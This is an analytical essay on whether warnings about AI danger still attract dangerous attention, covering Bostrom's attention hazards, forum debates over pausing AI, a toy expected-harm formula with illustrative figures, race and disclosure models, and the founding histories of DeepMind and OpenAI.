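# Whether attention hazards still matter now that AI is a top priority for states and firms

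## What an attention hazard is, and the claim that it is out of date

An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing people's attention to a dangerous possibility, even one that is already public. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the early 2010s, some of the people who worried about powerful AI also worried about saying so, because anyone who warns that a machine could endanger the world also reveals that it would be worth owning. Governments and investors now pursue advanced AI openly and at great expense, and many people have concluded that the old fear is obsolete. Whether they are right depends on whose attention would be drawn, and to what.

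### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogues ways true information can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He leaves out false information, such as a lie about a medicine, because the harm it can do is obvious.

Because the definition refers to "risk", a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, according to Convergence Analysis, a research group that wrote a guide to Bostrom's terms. When nobody has a specific harm in mind, the group prefers "potential information hazard", so that "information hazard" doesn't cover entire fields such as biology. The group also says that people often wrongly limit the term to knowledge that harms the person who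 has it, such as a film spoiler. The attention hazards that people fear from AI would mostly harm people other than those who have the knowledge.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and three of his six forms matter here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the idea that fission could drive a bomb, and a rival who sees a working bomb learns that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard arises when merely pointing to an especially potent idea or piece of data raises the risk, which Bostrom says can happen even when it is already "known".

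A bicycle lock can illustrate the difference between idea, data and attention hazards. Suppose a thief can open a popular model with a cheap household object. The idea is that the lock can be opened without its key, and a clever thief who hears only that may work out the rest. The data are the size of the object and the way to turn it. Now suppose a hobbyists' newsletter printed all of this ten years ago and hardly anyone read it. If a newspaper puts the flaw on its front page tomorrow, it will reveal nothing that wasn't already public, but more bicycles will probably be stolen that week. The attention hazard is the risk of those extra thefts.

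Bostrom argues that repeating a public fact can help an adversary by shortening his search. There are countless ways to do harm, and finding the one that best suits his purposes is an enormous job. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, he may infer that viruses are more promising to explore than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. He learns no technique from this, but he does learn how people who probably know the field better than he does rank the options. Bostrom also points out that the better defenders become at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the other side.

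Bostrom therefore calls it a mistake to think that further discussion of an idea can do no harm once the idea is public. More discussion makes the idea more salient. He also remarks that the "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much potential it has. An adversary who has already heard of an idea can still learn from how much people talk about it, because the amount of talk is evidence that informed people take it seriously. Attention can thus move someone from having heard of an idea to deciding that it deserves money and staff.

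Bostrom did not advocate silence. He notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom also declines to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He allows that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, but says that one likes to believe the opposite. The 2011 paper establishes that a public idea can pose an attention hazard, but it doesn't help estimate how large that hazard is.

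### Two worries under one name

In discussions of AI, the term covers two fears that have little in common except that, in both, talking about something leads more people to pursue it. One is that talking about AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) attracts people to build it, and so starts or speeds up a race. The other is that talking about a particular misuse, such as a way to use a language model in a cyberattack, attracts attackers.

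In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Siméon Campos (writing as simeon_c, 2022) observed that it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful. A campaigner who tries to frighten the public may therefore persuade a defence ministry to join the AI race sooner.

People who respond this way need not wish anyone harm. In the comments under his post, Campos described the reaction he feared from almost any country: a rival is building bad AGI, so we had better build the safe kind first. He thought a government that mainly fears misuse has a sensible reason to want to be first, while one that accepts the danger of accidents may still race because it thinks itself more competent than the others. In both cases the government believes the warning and the race speeds up anyway, so explaining the danger better would not necessarily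 prevent this.

A commenter on *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, a post discussed below, argued that better framing could give officials less reason to race for artificial superintelligence. The commenter proposed that campaigners distinguish the power to do good, the power to deter an enemy and the power to do indiscriminate harm. An engineered pandemic virus offers only the last of these, so it is of little use to whoever gets it, and officials might come to see superintelligence the same way. That may be so, but campaigners would have to compete with AI companies, which tell the same officials every week about the good their systems will do.

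Bostrom's search argument fits the misuse worry closely, because an attacker is choosing among methods. It fits the race worry more loosely, because a government is choosing among priorities, and AGI has to compete with every other claim on the budget. The two worries might also end differently. The race worry concerns one general idea, that machines could soon do most of what people do, and once an audience is well aware of it, repeating it will draw in few new builders. Misuses are many and specific, and each new generation of models can bring others that nobody has discussed yet.

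The race worry and the misuse worry also concern different people. *Top-tier actors* are the leading AI companies, their large investors and the governments of the major AI powers. *Lower-tier actors* are smaller states, criminal groups, terrorist groups and individuals, who have far fewer resources and less technical knowledge. The race worry is chiefly about the top tier, because hardly anyone else can afford a race. The misuse worry covers both tiers but applies more to the lower one, which has fewer experts to do the searching and so gains more from a free ranking. The boundary between the tiers is rough. Campos thought that even France could put $50 billion into AGI on its own and considerably shorten the time to its arrival. If so, France does not fit well in the lower tier.

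### The ship that has sailed

The claim that attention hazards are out of date is about the race worry, although people often state it as if it covered every attention hazard. According to the argument, there was a case for staying quiet when few powerful actors cared about AGI, because a public warning could change what they did. Now that those actors care, more attention adds little, and the case for staying quiet is gone. This conclusion follows only if the actors who now care are the ones who matter for the hazard in question.

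The forum post *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* noted that the dangers, above all a large grab for power, were straightforward and had been public for a long time. Many people in the effective altruism movement thought the companies had a real chance of success within 10 to 50 years, while most of the rest of the world seemed extremely sceptical. An attention hazard ought to be large under these conditions, when the idea is in print but powerful people are not paying attention to it.

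Campos posted his advice on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He recommended that people who expected AGI before 2030 avoid publicising its risks to the general public. He was only 60 per cent confident that this advice was more important if AGI came before 2030 than if it came later. He also said the advice held only while governments knew little about AGI. If they were already discussing it, he thought talking about accidental risks was probably a good strategy.

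The argument over whether the clause had already taken effect began the next day. Karl von Wendt, a science fiction novelist who disclosed that he was about to publish a book on the subject, doubted that public communication would sway anyone, because he thought everyone able to play a role in building AGI was already trying. He cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the nation which leads in AI will rule the world. Campos replied that von Wendt was badly wrong about what powerful people knew. He reported that very few people at an AI World Summit two months earlier had even heard of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guessed that spending on the largest training runs did not exceed $200 million, a tiny amount compared with the $20 trillion American economy. He also said that officials who spoke of "AI" mostly meant other, older techniques. Haydn Belfield, another commenter, added that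 Putin had been encouraging a group of schoolchildren to study science and had said similar things about several other technologies.

That exchange shows why it is hard to prove quickly that powerful people are paying attention to AGI. A head of state can praise AI without thinking about AGI, or think about AGI without believing in it enough to spend money on it. Campos thought there was an even chance that French president Emmanuel Macron would already be racing to build AGI if he had any deep understanding of what it would bring. Campos also expected the products of 2023 to make nearly everyone who mattered aware of AGI, so he and von Wendt disagreed mainly about when the claim would become true.

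Von Wendt made a second argument on 22 December. He wrote that progress in AI draws people to AGI, that public discussion of the dangers has little to do with it, and that keeping quiet for fear of encouraging investment was "both naive and counterproductive". This is a stronger position than the claim that the hazard is out of date, which implies that early warnings could once draw people to AGI. If von Wendt was right, the hazard was never large.

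The founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, makes that concession outright. He was responding to *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, a post that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a site for debate about AI risk. Its author, whom one commenter addresses as Tamsin, is probably Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, an organisation that works on the theory of AI agents. According to the post, many people who heard the early warnings about powerful AI decided that nobody should build it, and a few decided that they should be the ones to build it. The author did not think the warnings had been worse than doing nothing, since they also produced a field of research on making AI safe. (Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the early advocacy had contributed to the founding of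 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.) The author's new worry was that campaigners were about to give the same warnings to politicians, who have more power to do harm. The author thought such campaigning had about a 50:50 chance of doing net good.

PauseAI's founder answered that if one could travel back in time and keep the idea that "AI can be very powerful" from going mainstream, it would probably be right to do so. But he thought it was too late, because ChatGPT had grown faster than any app before it, the company behind it was announcing its intention to build AGI, and billions were flowing into the field. He then went further than saturation, the point at which nearly everyone in an audience already knows of an idea. He argued that people had heard that AI could be powerful but not that a pause was possible, so more talk would mainly spread the second idea. He cited polls in which over 70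 per cent of people favoured slowing AI down and over 60 per cent would support a ban on AI smarter than humans. This is the best form of the claim because it gives a reason to expect further attention to do good, as well as no harm. However, its evidence concerns the general public and a popular product, while the worry about a race concerns governments and company leaders.

Greg Colbourn summed up the claim in the same debate on the Effective Altruism Forum when he wrote that "this ship has long since sailed". Colbourn founded CEEALAR (formerly the EA Hotel) and campaigns for a global moratorium on AGI. The exchange dates from late 2023 or soon after, since he already pairs Anthropic with Amazon, which first invested in it that September. He thought the race between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was enough to end the world by itself, and that these companies already had the money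 and the best talent. In his view, governments that joined in might even slow things down by further dividing the talent and the supply of chips. He wanted an international treaty against the spread of AGI, and thought the chance of getting one was worth the risk of drawing governments' attention to the technology.

Another participant replied that whether it is too late to limit attention to AI is a matter of degree. Attention could still rise, the participant argued, so it was still worth asking whether to push for more or less of it. The answer would depend on the size of the effects, since a treaty could probably gain only a few years. Someone on LessWrong made the same point about governments, which "could still pay less attention" because countless other things compete for it and they may never focus on AI if nobody keeps bringing it up. Colbourn agreed that the question was one of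 degree, but his priority was still to gain those few years.

His concession weakens the simplest argument that attention hazards are out of date, which is that states and firms already know AI is important. That argument is not enough if awareness comes in degrees and the later degrees matter most, as when a government moves from a strategy paper to a budget. A more modest argument is that each further warning adds less risk than the one before. This can still support speaking out, provided that the added risk has become small compared with the good a warning does. One commenter on LessWrong argued that the risk was small even for governments that did take an interest, because they had not committed themselves to training their own frontier models and so had little effect on the pace of frontier development. The commenter thought this was probably because governments guessed that they could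 not keep up with private firms. That was a judgement about governments at the time, and it would no longer hold if they began to fund or direct the leading companies.

The modest version of the claim still applies only to top-tier actors. Lower-tier actors may still overlook a specific capability until a warning points them to it. By their own account in an internal memo, al-Qaeda's leaders had overlooked biological weapons until their enemies kept talking about them. Withholding a warning has drawbacks even when the hazard is real, because it also keeps the warning from people who could have prepared a defence.

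## When extra attention adds risk: a simple model

Colbourn and his critics agreed that limiting attention to AI is a question of degree. A short formula can make the degree explicit, because anyone who uses it has to estimate how many actors a message will reach for the first time and what they will do next. The numbers in the worked example below are invented to show how the quantities interact, and they don't estimate the actual danger.

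### The formula

Take a single message, such as a speech telling ministers that AI will decide the next war, or an article about a neglected way to attack a water company. For each tier, let N be the number of actors and a the share who are already aware of the option that the message points to. Only the remaining N(1 − a) can learn of it from the message. Let r be the chance that the message makes one of these unaware actors seriously consider the option, q the chance that such an actor then succeeds, and H the harm that a success causes. The expected added harm in that tier is

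N × (1 − a) × r × q × H

and the total is the sum over the tiers. "Success" means something different in each tier. For a government or a leading company it means starting or speeding up a project that ends in disaster, and for a criminal group it means carrying out an attack. The units of harm are arbitrary.

Suppose the top tier has 10 actors, of whom 98 per cent are aware. The expected number of unaware actors is 0.2, or roughly a one-in-five chance that one government or company has missed the idea. If half of the unaware would respond, half of those would succeed and a success does 1,000 units of harm, the message adds 50 units of expected harm. Suppose the lower tier has 10,000 actors, of whom only 5 per cent are aware. If one in 50,000 of the unaware would both respond and succeed, and a success does 100 units of harm, the message adds 19 units, or 190 if AI assistance makes success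 ten times as likely.

| | Top tier | Lower tier | Lower tier with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, number of actors | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| a, share already aware | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| r, chance that an unaware actor responds | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| q, chance of success | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| H, harm from a success | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Added harm | 50 | 19 | 190 |

The claim that attention hazards are out of date is a claim about a, the share of actors who are already aware. If only 20 per cent of the top tier had been aware in the early 2010s, with everything else unchanged, the same message would have added 2,000 units of harm instead of 50. The rise in awareness since then would have removed 97.5 per cent of the hazard, so the claim is strong where awareness has risen. In the lower tier, the jump from 19 to 190 comes entirely from q, which can rise without anyone paying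 more attention. Trials would have to measure how much AI assistance raises q, and the true value of a depends on what states and firms are attending to.

### Late news, and actors who already know

People who learn of an option from the message would usually have heard of it eventually, but the formula counts them as if they never would. Suppose actors spread their attempts evenly over five years, and those unaware of the option would notice it within six months anyway, perhaps because of a product launch. The message then adds only the attempts they make during those six months, a tenth of the total. The top tier's figure falls from 50 to 5, and the lower tier's figures fall from 19 and 190 to 1.9 and 19.

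Any speaker can claim this discount, but it isn't always justified. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discuss researchers who excuse a risky publication because another group will soon publish the same thing. They recommend that researchers ignore this excuse and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". The same test applies to campaigners. The discount is sound if ministers would have noticed AGI within six months because of ChatGPT. But if they would have noticed because ten other campaigners were about to give the same speech, each speaker adds little while the campaign as a whole is responsible for the full effect.

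The formula also leaves out actors who already know of the option but, as Bostrom warned, may take it more seriously when people keep discussing it. Let e be the rise in each aware actor's chance of causing harm. The extra term is

N × a × e × H

and in the top tier an e of just 0.01 adds 98 units. That is almost twice the original 50 and about twenty times the 5 left after the discount for timing. An e of about one in two thousand would be enough to match that 5. As a approaches 1, the harm from newly aware actors disappears and the harm from aware ones reaches its maximum, so saturated awareness does not imply zero effect. The discount for timing doesn't automatically apply here either, since these actors aren't waiting to find anything out. It would apply only if their extra effort soon faded, or if something else would soon have prompted it.

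In the lower tier, e has to be far smaller because the chance of success is already so low. If e = 0.0001, which is a tenth of the chance of success without AI assistance, the extra term adds 5 units.

A warning can also make aware actors more careful, which makes e negative. At e = −0.01, the same speech to the same ten actors removes 98 units of harm. PauseAI's founder was in effect claiming that e had become negative, while Campos feared that it was positive. Once nearly everyone in the top tier is aware, the dispute over speaking to them is mostly about whether e is positive or negative, and counting how many have heard of AGI won't settle it.

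The total must be weighed against the harm that the warning prevents. Suppose the warning prompts defenders to build something that foils a share d of all attempts from the first day. Suppose also that actors who already know of the option pursue it as often, and succeed as often, as those who would learn of it from the warning, and leave e aside. Without the warning, attempts come only from the aware share, a, while with it they come from the whole tier, but defenders foil a share d of them. The warning therefore reduces harm only if d is greater than 1 − a. In a tier where 98 per cent are aware, defenders need to stop more than 2 per cent of attempts. In a tier where 5 per cent are aware, they need to stop more than 95 per cent, which few defences manage. If the unaware would have noticed within six months anyway, that threshold drops to 9.5 per cent.

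Both q and H cancel out of this comparison. AI assistance that makes every attacker ten times as likely to succeed raises the expected harm tenfold, but it doesn't change how good the defence must be to justify speaking. Under these assumptions, whether to speak depends on how obscure the option is, how long it would stay obscure and how well people can defend against it. The severity of the attack determines how much harm results from wrongly speaking or wrongly staying silent.

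### Rivals who react to each other

Governments and companies in a race plainly change their behavior in response to one another, which adding up actors one at a time doesn't account for. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when competitors adjust their caution to one another.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so at full enmity a rival's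 success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

Armstrong and his co-authors solved for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, under three assumptions about what teams know. For two teams at full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero when no team knows any capability (even its own), 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when every team knows everyone's. Making capabilities public raises the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too.

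The order of the last two can change. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risks are 50 per cent under ignorance, 78 per cent under private knowledge and 67 per cent under public knowledge. Ignorance is still the safest. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to that state, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Visible progress since then must have removed much of this ignorance, regardless of what campaigners said.

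This result concerns information about how far each team has got. A general warning that AI is dangerous doesn't reveal that, but a warning that cites a rival's latest results does. The worry about races is closer to another result, on the number of teams. At full enmity and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent under ignorance, and from 42 to 67 per cent when capabilities are public. A sixth team adds only another four to seven percentage points. A warning that turns a two-team race into a five-team one is therefore far worse than a warning that adds one more team to an already crowded race. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win.

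In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states racing for a dangerous military technology. A quantity called decisiveness determines how reliably the leading state wins. At a decisiveness of 1, a state with a half-point lead has a 62 per cent chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 10, its chance is more than 99 per cent. A low value suits early research, when nobody is sure what works, and a high value suits a field in which everybody knows what to build next.

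They found that rivals may learn from publicity that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they cut corners. Publicity lowers the risk overall when luck matters a lot, because cutting corners then gains a state little, and raises it when a small lead settles the race. In their simulation of two very hostile states, publicity starts to raise the risk when decisiveness, the degree to which a lead settles the race, reaches about 6. As in the earlier model, the risk when states don't know even their own capability is never higher than when each knows only its own.

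The article matches these results with episodes from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans couldn't check, believed they were behind and built in a hurry. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles against the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure of the real Soviet numbers might have prevented the rush. Sputnik is their example of the opposite effect. It showed the Americans publicly that a close rival had moved ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The article has one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, and because the four cases were chosen to fit these combinations, they illustrate the theory but don't test it.

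Emery-Xu and his co-authors also warned that "giving in to the hype" could raise the danger unnecessarily when the hype is unfounded, because a state that believes progress is rapid and certain will treat the race as decisive and take more risks. A campaigner who tells ministers that AGI is three years away and that more computing power guarantees it may have this effect on states that were already racing. So e can be positive even if no one learns of a new option. The same mechanism applies when the forecast is accurate, so being honest about timelines does not prevent it.

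The main limit of their model, for the race worry, is that both states are in the race from the start, so it doesn't cover a government that joins because of a warning. The co-authors acknowledge this and note that most states have never invested in nuclear weapons. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a separate analysis of when states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks, offers some reassurance about weak entrants. It finds that a laggard that isn't very capable doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

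Openness looks better when rivals can respond to each other over time. In the models by Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's teams, each racer chooses its level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

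Whether the firms race depends on how large that risk is. Below a lower cutoff, they race. Above a higher one, racing regardless of what the other firm does no longer makes sense, and they can keep pace with safety research instead. Between the two, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The cutoffs depend on how much a firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. If its own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of top speed, the cutoffs are hazard rates of 0.5 and 1.

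Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as when companies use powerful models internally before releasing them. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. With a long delay, a firm that breaks the understanding can build a large lead before the other finds out. In a one-off race, news that a rival is close behind increases the danger. But in a continuing contest, news of a rival's progress can reduce the danger, because each firm can hold back knowing that it would soon see the other cheat.

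The firms in this model already know how large the risk is. Real firms may not, and if they underestimate it, a convincing warning could raise their estimate past a cutoff above which they show restraint. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms consider only the damage to their own profits, so a warning about the fate of humanity would not change these firms' behavior unless it also persuaded them that they would go out of business.

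### Attackers and defenders

Race models are little help in analyzing criminals and terrorists, who aren't competing to build AGI. Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, provide the most useful framework for this lower tier. They wrote it after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish flaws once the software's maker has had time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments apply to AI.

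They start with what attackers gain. A publication helps an attacker less if he would have worked out the knowledge anyway or heard it from other attackers. It also helps him less if he would never read it, couldn't understand it or lacks something else he needs to use it. These factors correspond roughly to a, r and q. Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, if the news brings more people to work on it, if an effective remedy exists and if the remedy is easy to spread.

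Disclosure most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." This excludes a leading intelligence agency, which could discover the knowledge itself, and a clumsy amateur, who couldn't use it. Who falls in the zone also depends on the form of the disclosure. Working attack code, for instance, brings in people with hardly any skill. An AI assistant that supplies the missing steps should have a similar effect, even if the publication contained only an idea.

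Disclosure works unusually well for software flaws, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates carry it to millions of machines. Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to an office building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe think that many misuses of AI are more like the master key problem than a software flaw, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

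The two authors tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They measured none of the factors, and they set aside benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth. Their reasoning also favours openness when AI is misused against ordinary software that someone can patch. They were writing about research papers that contain new knowledge, but attention is still relevant because their framework includes whether attackers will notice and understand a publication, which depends partly on where it appears and how it is presented.

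Shevlane and Dafoe directly contradict anyone who would extend the ship-has-sailed argument to misuse. In discussions of GPT-2, people asked whether hostile states already had researchers who could build such a model. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that it is misleading to consider only the most capable wrongdoers rather than all of them. They also observe that raising the alarm is redundant when a technology has only one obvious misuse, and most valuable when it has many hidden ones. But that is also when Bostrom's adversary gains most from having someone narrow his search. The warnings that help defenders most may therefore also help attackers most, and the outcome depends largely on which side acts faster.

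*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives an equation for how much different actors gain from the release of an AI model that anyone can download, and the same logic applies to warnings. Withholding a model delays an actor only until that actor finds a substitute, so a release adds most to whoever would have waited longest. With the paper's illustrative rates, and a model equally useful to everyone, a release gives a sophisticated adversary about 39 per cent of the model's value at one year, because the adversary would probably have found a substitute by then. Defenders get about 50 per cent, and opportunists, who have almost no other source, get nearly all of it. By analogy, the adversary's smaller gain supports speaking about AGI to states already aware of it, while the opportunists' larger gain supports caution about specific misuses.

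Commey also calculates how much it helps to tell defenders first. If they need two years on average to put a protection in place and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a private head start of one year works only 11 per cent of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another formal study of AI release, concludes that when both sides use the same released model, the defender's only remaining head start comes from having the newest model while the adversary is a generation behind. Warning the right people early is therefore of little use if they can't act early.

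### What no model can settle

Commey tested how much his conclusions depend on his assumptions, using 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Controlled access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers, was the best policy in 7.7 per cent of cases when he kept the inputs within narrow ranges and in 32.3 per cent when he widened them. The formula for added harm is at least as sensitive. If the chance that a lower-tier actor responds to a message is between 0.002 and 0.2, the estimate of 19 units becomes a range from 1.9 to 190, and nobody has evidence to narrow that range.

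Some of the terms can be measured. Surveys, budgets and parliamentary records show roughly how many actors are aware, and experimenters can give novices an AI assistant and see how much further they get. The terms r and e are much harder to measure because they concern the difference between what happened after a statement and what would have happened without it. A government that funds an AI programme after a warning might have funded it anyway, and its officials may not know whether it would have. The benefit of speaking is hard to measure for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many questions remain open about how to steer the balance between offence and defence, and that tools for finding software flaws may help attackers as well as defenders.

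Better measurement would also create problems. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that a risk model's raw numbers were less transferable between settings than its structure, and more sensitive. A reliable figure for how often beginners succeed at one kind of attack might therefore be a poor guide to the next kind. Publishing a full set of such figures would give attackers the ranking that Bostrom worried about.

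## Did early warnings about AI help to start the race?

Nobody can observe what founders or investors would have done without hearing a warning, but the order of events is known, as is much of what the founders wrote to each other. People who say that early warnings backfired mostly point to DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015. If warnings caused either company to be founded, or to be founded some years sooner, then it was reasonable in the early 2010s to worry that warnings could start a race, even if that worry no longer applies.

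### How DeepMind found its first investor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, wanted to build AI before he became the best-known person warning that it could kill everyone. In 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to create a friendly AI that could improve itself, and it turned to the danger from unfriendly AI only later. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference about machines that would surpass human intelligence. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the fourth summit and that Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000.

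Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google* that Thiel told the audience at that Summit he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the Singularity, the runaway improvement of machines, taking too long to arrive. He said the world needed new technology to escape economic decline.

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the Summit. He gave his talk in August 2010 and used the word "AGI" on stage, but Hodson says he really wanted a minute with Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) describes a party at Thiel's house where Hassabis won him over with a remark about why the bishop and the knight balance each other in chess. DeepMind was officially founded on 15 November 2010. It raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million.

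In *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, a 2024 opinion piece in Salon, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that without the Summit, DeepMind might never have started, or at least not when it did. The claim about timing is easy to believe, since Thiel, whom Hassabis met there, provided 70 per cent of the first money. But neither man was responding to a warning. Hassabis had told a Japanese board-game master in 1997 that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player, and Thiel wanted AGI sooner. The Summit gave them a place to meet. It still fits Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard, because a conference that draws attention to AGI can attract people who want to build it, whether its speakers fear AGI or welcome it.

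Two of DeepMind's later investors had heard warnings about AI. Yudkowsky's blog posts persuaded Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that AGI could threaten humanity's survival, and Torres notes that Tallinn then invested in DeepMind in 2011. But his fund invested after the first round and ended up with only about 1 per cent of the company. The other investor, Elon Musk, met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and showed him around his rocket factory. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war, an asteroid or a collapse of civilisation struck the Earth. *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, reports that Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats.

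Musk's investment in DeepMind may have mattered more than its size suggests. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a history of DeepMind written with long access to Hassabis. According to *Book review*, an online essay about it, Musk bragged of his stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. If so, Hassabis's warning about AI helped lead, through Musk, to the purchase of his laboratory by one of the richest firms in the world. But Google didn't need Musk to interest it in AI. Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Hodson reports that Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Google paid $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014, and Facebook had offered more.

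### How OpenAI came about

The usual account of OpenAI starts with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which appeared in the summer of 2014 and argued that a machine much cleverer than people could be impossible to control. In August Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he called AI our biggest existential threat. He also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which used it for AI safety research.

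Bostrom's book doesn't explain all of Musk's alarm about AI, because Hassabis had warned him two years before it came out. Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, months before the book was published, and *Book review* says that he turned against Hassabis after DeepMind chose Google instead. The book may have given Musk better arguments, but he already feared AI and had a rival in Hassabis by then.

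In a 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*). A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* says that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once that year.

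Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles them, beginning with one from 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Campos would later fear that governments would react in the same way.

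By 24 June Altman had a plan for a first team of seven to ten people, with safety as a "first-class requirement". He and Musk had also been discussing a public letter calling for regulation. Altman suggested releasing this warning only after the laboratory, itself a new competitor, was under way, when he expected more people to support the letter. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

The Verge's catalogue of exhibits from the 2026 trial includes that exchange and one from October 2015 in which Altman suggested that Musk start with a $100 million commitment. In November Musk insisted that they announce $1 billion, because anything near $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI says the non-profit in fact raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The announcement may have done more than the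 money to make OpenAI look like a serious rival. Three days before the launch on 11 December, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch was to attract talent.

Fear of DeepMind recurs in these messages. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk also had a personal quarrel with Page. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history of the race at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page told him that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

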